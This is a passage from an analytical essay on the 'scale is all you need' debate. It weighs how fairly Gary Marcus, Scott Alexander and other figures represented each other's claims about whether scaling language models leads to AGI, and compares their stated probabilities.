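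Marcus was also inconsistent. He admitted that the name was unfair but then called the thread "a pure statement of scaling-über-alles". Still, he gave readers the list they needed to judge for themselves, called de Freitas brilliant, and said there was nothing wrong with pursuing the approach. He wasn't trying to end the discussion, so by Aikin and Casey's standard the essay isn't a fallacious straw man. It does contain a little of the weak man, because a Twitter thread is an easier target than the long argument for scaling that Gwern had published two years earlier.

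Marcus's later descriptions of the hypothesis varied. In one, also from 2022, he defined it as the idea that AGI might arise "from larger scale without fundamental new innovation". That is a good definition of the incremental version, and much fairer than the name.

But in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025), Marcus described it as the idea that AGI would come "simply by adding more and more data and GPUs" (the processors used to train AI). He offered de Freitas's post as an example, but replaced everything in its list after "compute efficient" with "[etc]". The omitted items included memory, modalities and innovative data, which most clearly conflict with his description. Marcus may only have wanted to save space, but the omission distorts the post in a way that the 2022 essay did not.

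### Marcus and Alexander

In June 2022, Marcus complained that he was the victim of a straw man himself. Scott Alexander had defended scaling on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He argued that GPT-2, with about 1 billion parameters, reasoned badly, and that GPT-3, with about 100 billion, reasoned better. He put the human brain at 100 trillion, a figure he himself called irresponsible, which would make it 1,000 times larger than GPT-3. Alexander concluded that GPT-3's mistakes were not strong evidence that a brain-sized model would fail.

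In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus quoted Alexander as writing that, according to Marcus, "GPT's failures prove that purely statistical AI is a dead end". Marcus objected to the word "prove", saying he would never claim to have proven anything. He had called the failures evidence, and a sign that it was time to consider investing in other approaches.

Marcus was right about the word, and Alexander seems to have accepted the correction, because the post now has "provide evidence" where Marcus quoted "prove". A later passage still describes Marcus as arguing that GPT's ridiculous mistakes prove it lacks common sense. But the distortion mattered little to Alexander's case, because his argument from size works just as well against somebody who calls GPT-3's failures strong evidence.

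Marcus's language also invites the stronger reading. He asked whether scaling up existing kinds of network could produce AGI, answered "no way", and then put the odds at less than 20 per cent. If he meant anything close to 20 per cent, "no way" was an exaggeration.

Marcus also complained that Alexander had made him look like a lone lunatic. He listed ten other people with concerns about large models, including the computer scientists Melanie Mitchell and Judea Pearl. One of Marcus's readers pointed out that some of the criticism he cited, about offensive material in the training data, had no bearing on whether scaling would reach AGI. Alexander also hadn't said that Marcus was alone, and had written that the story of the past ten years was "everyone expecting this to break down".

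The exchange improved when they turned to probabilities.

| Claim about AGI, when it arrives | Alexander | Marcus |
|---|---|---|
| It will have needed a further paradigm shift | 60% | 90% |
| It will have needed the deliberate addition of symbolic methods | 34% | 80% |

So the man defending scaling thought AGI would probably need a new paradigm, even though he defined the old one broadly. He gave a 40 per cent chance to "no further paradigm shift", which covered any AI that differed from those of 2022 about as much as they differed from the AIs of 2015. The transformer arrived in 2017, so his definition allows for another change of that size. His 40 per cent therefore includes part of the breakthrough version as well as the incremental one.

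Marcus would count it as a paradigm shift if the field used a language model as one component of a larger system, with a memory that stores and retrieves statements. Many agents now keep notes in files and look them up. By the definitions each gave in 2022, Marcus could call such an agent a new paradigm, and Alexander could call it a language model with a few additions.

Only one promise in the exchange concerned the literal version, and it will probably never be tested. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had asked what GPT-10 would still fail at if nobody added new ideas. Marcus answered that he would post a video admitting he was wrong if it were just a bigger GPT-3, with "no extra bells and whistles", and could watch whole films and answer subtle questions about the characters. Developers have been adding to GPT-3's methods ever since, and nobody has a reason to build the model he described.

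### A dominant view that nobody held

The slogan "scale is all you need" plays on the title of the 2017 transformer paper, *Attention Is All You Need*. According to slides Marcus used for a 2023 talk, it caught on after DALL-E 2 appeared in 2022. People could buy it on a T-shirt. The slogan states the literal version of the claim, without the conditions that Gwern and Amodei attach, and it has no obvious author to ask what it meant.

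In December 2025, Marcus, in *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead*, called this "the dominant view for the last half decade" and said it had shaped research, investment and government policy. If he is right, some serious people must have held it. Marcus doesn't contradict himself, because he has always been willing to name believers. In a *New York Times* article that Mind Matters (2025) quotes, he said that Altman, Amodei and "countless other tech leaders and investors" had put far too much faith in scaling. But a critic who says both that the view was dominant and that nobody serious held it has to explain how those claims fit together.

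Perhaps investors believed it and researchers didn't. Marcus allows for this in his December post, where he also mentions "so many academics who never believed in scaling in the first place". He estimated in early 2025 that investors had put about half a trillion dollars into the idea. A few hundred people who control that much money can set the direction of a field even if most of its researchers disagree, and the surveys suggest that most did. This explains a good deal, but only if people such as Amodei, who helped develop GPT-3, count as businessmen and not as experts. Investors could also expect to profit if only the continuation claim were true.

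Alternatively, experts may have once believed it and since changed their minds. Sutskever's move away from scaling fits this explanation, but the 2022 survey doesn't, because support among language researchers was already low then, even though their colleagues thought it was high.

Marcus offers one piece of evidence that experts did believe scaling alone would lead to AGI. He recalled in 2025 that after his March 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, "almost the entire elite of deep learning fought back", and he named LeCun among those who ridiculed him. But in June 2022 he had written that he and LeCun were "in complete agreement" that scale alone probably wouldn't be enough. LeCun had mocked the idea of a wall, and someone can deny that progress is about to stop without thinking that scale will lead to AGI. The ridicule is therefore good evidence that the continuation claim was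 popular, but not that experts accepted the sufficiency claim.

That distinction resolves most of the tension. The continuation claim dominated the large laboratories, where the recipe and incremental versions also had influential supporters. The literal version appeared in a slogan and on a T-shirt, but hardly any researchers would defend it in detail. Critics who attribute it to the laboratories are usually shortening a longer claim. Stanford's natural language processing group, as Marcus quotes it, described the 2023 strategy of OpenAI and Anthropic as "simply scaling up model size, data, compute, and dollars spent" until they reached AGI or superintelligence. That description omits the breakthrough that Altman was publicly asking for in 2023 and the conditions that Amodei described that year.

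### The charge of retreat

Critics can reply that supporters of scaling invite the misunderstanding. On this account, supporters claim that scale is all anyone needs, attract attention and money, and then say when questioned that they also meant better data, RL, memory and tools. Critics who took the original claim literally then appear to have attacked a straw man.

Aikin and Casey call an argument that somebody has improved on its owner's behalf an "iron man". Their example is Eric Cantor, a Republican congressman who denied in an interview that Ronald Reagan had ever raised taxes. The interviewer, Lesley Stahl, correctly told him that Reagan had. A blogger then accused Stahl of dishonesty, defending Cantor on the grounds that income tax rates were much lower by the end of Reagan's presidency, which was a different claim from the one Cantor had made. In the same way, anyone who now reads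 "scale is all you need" as "scale, plus RL, plus several years of good engineering" is being unfair to the people who criticised the slogan in 2022.

Whether a supporter retreated depends on what that person had published before the objections came. Gwern had set out his conditions by 2020 and Amodei by 2023, before RL for reasoning became common. De Freitas put his list in the same post as his slogan, "The Game is Over!" The charge of retreating therefore fails against all three.

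It fails against Alexander as well. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he argues that extrapolating from current scaling may be the best way to forecast AI even if language models never become AGI. This is consistent with his defence of scaling in 2022, when he was "close to 50-50" on whether scaling would produce a real model of the world and said that language models might become powerful or dangerous without thinking as people do.

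The charge is fairer against anyone who asserts the sufficiency claim but defends it with evidence for something weaker. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin distinguish claims about abilities from claims about prediction error, and a supporter who promises AGI but answers a challenge with a chart of prediction error has swapped one for the other. A reader of Marcus's newsletter similarly complained that the hypothesis relies on the ambiguity of words such as "big" and "more". Supporters can't be shown to be wrong if they never say how much more scale AGI requires.

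Supporters can also retreat by changing what they mean by AGI. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor accused AI companies' chief executives of watering down the term to save face after naively predicting AGI in three years. They gave no names, which makes the accusation hard to check, and it doesn't fit Hassabis, whose definition is more demanding than most. But the tactic would work, because scaling is much more likely to reach AGI if AGI means a competent office assistant.

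Marcus's claim has become easier to defend over the years. In March 2022 he wrote that deep learning was hitting a wall. By February 2025, after OpenAI and others had released reasoning models, he claimed that "pure scaling" had failed. He called the extra computation these models use when answering "a new thing to try to scale", and expected it to help for a while on some problems. Because his claim was now limited to "pure" scaling, nothing those models went on to achieve could refute it, but it also no longer contradicted Amodei. In December 2025 he wrote of the idea that scaling would reach AGI, "I said it would never work. It didn't." Few researchers had disagreed with him if he meant the literal version of that idea. If he meant the recipe version, the laboratories were still trying it, and in the following year it produced proofs of famous conjectures.
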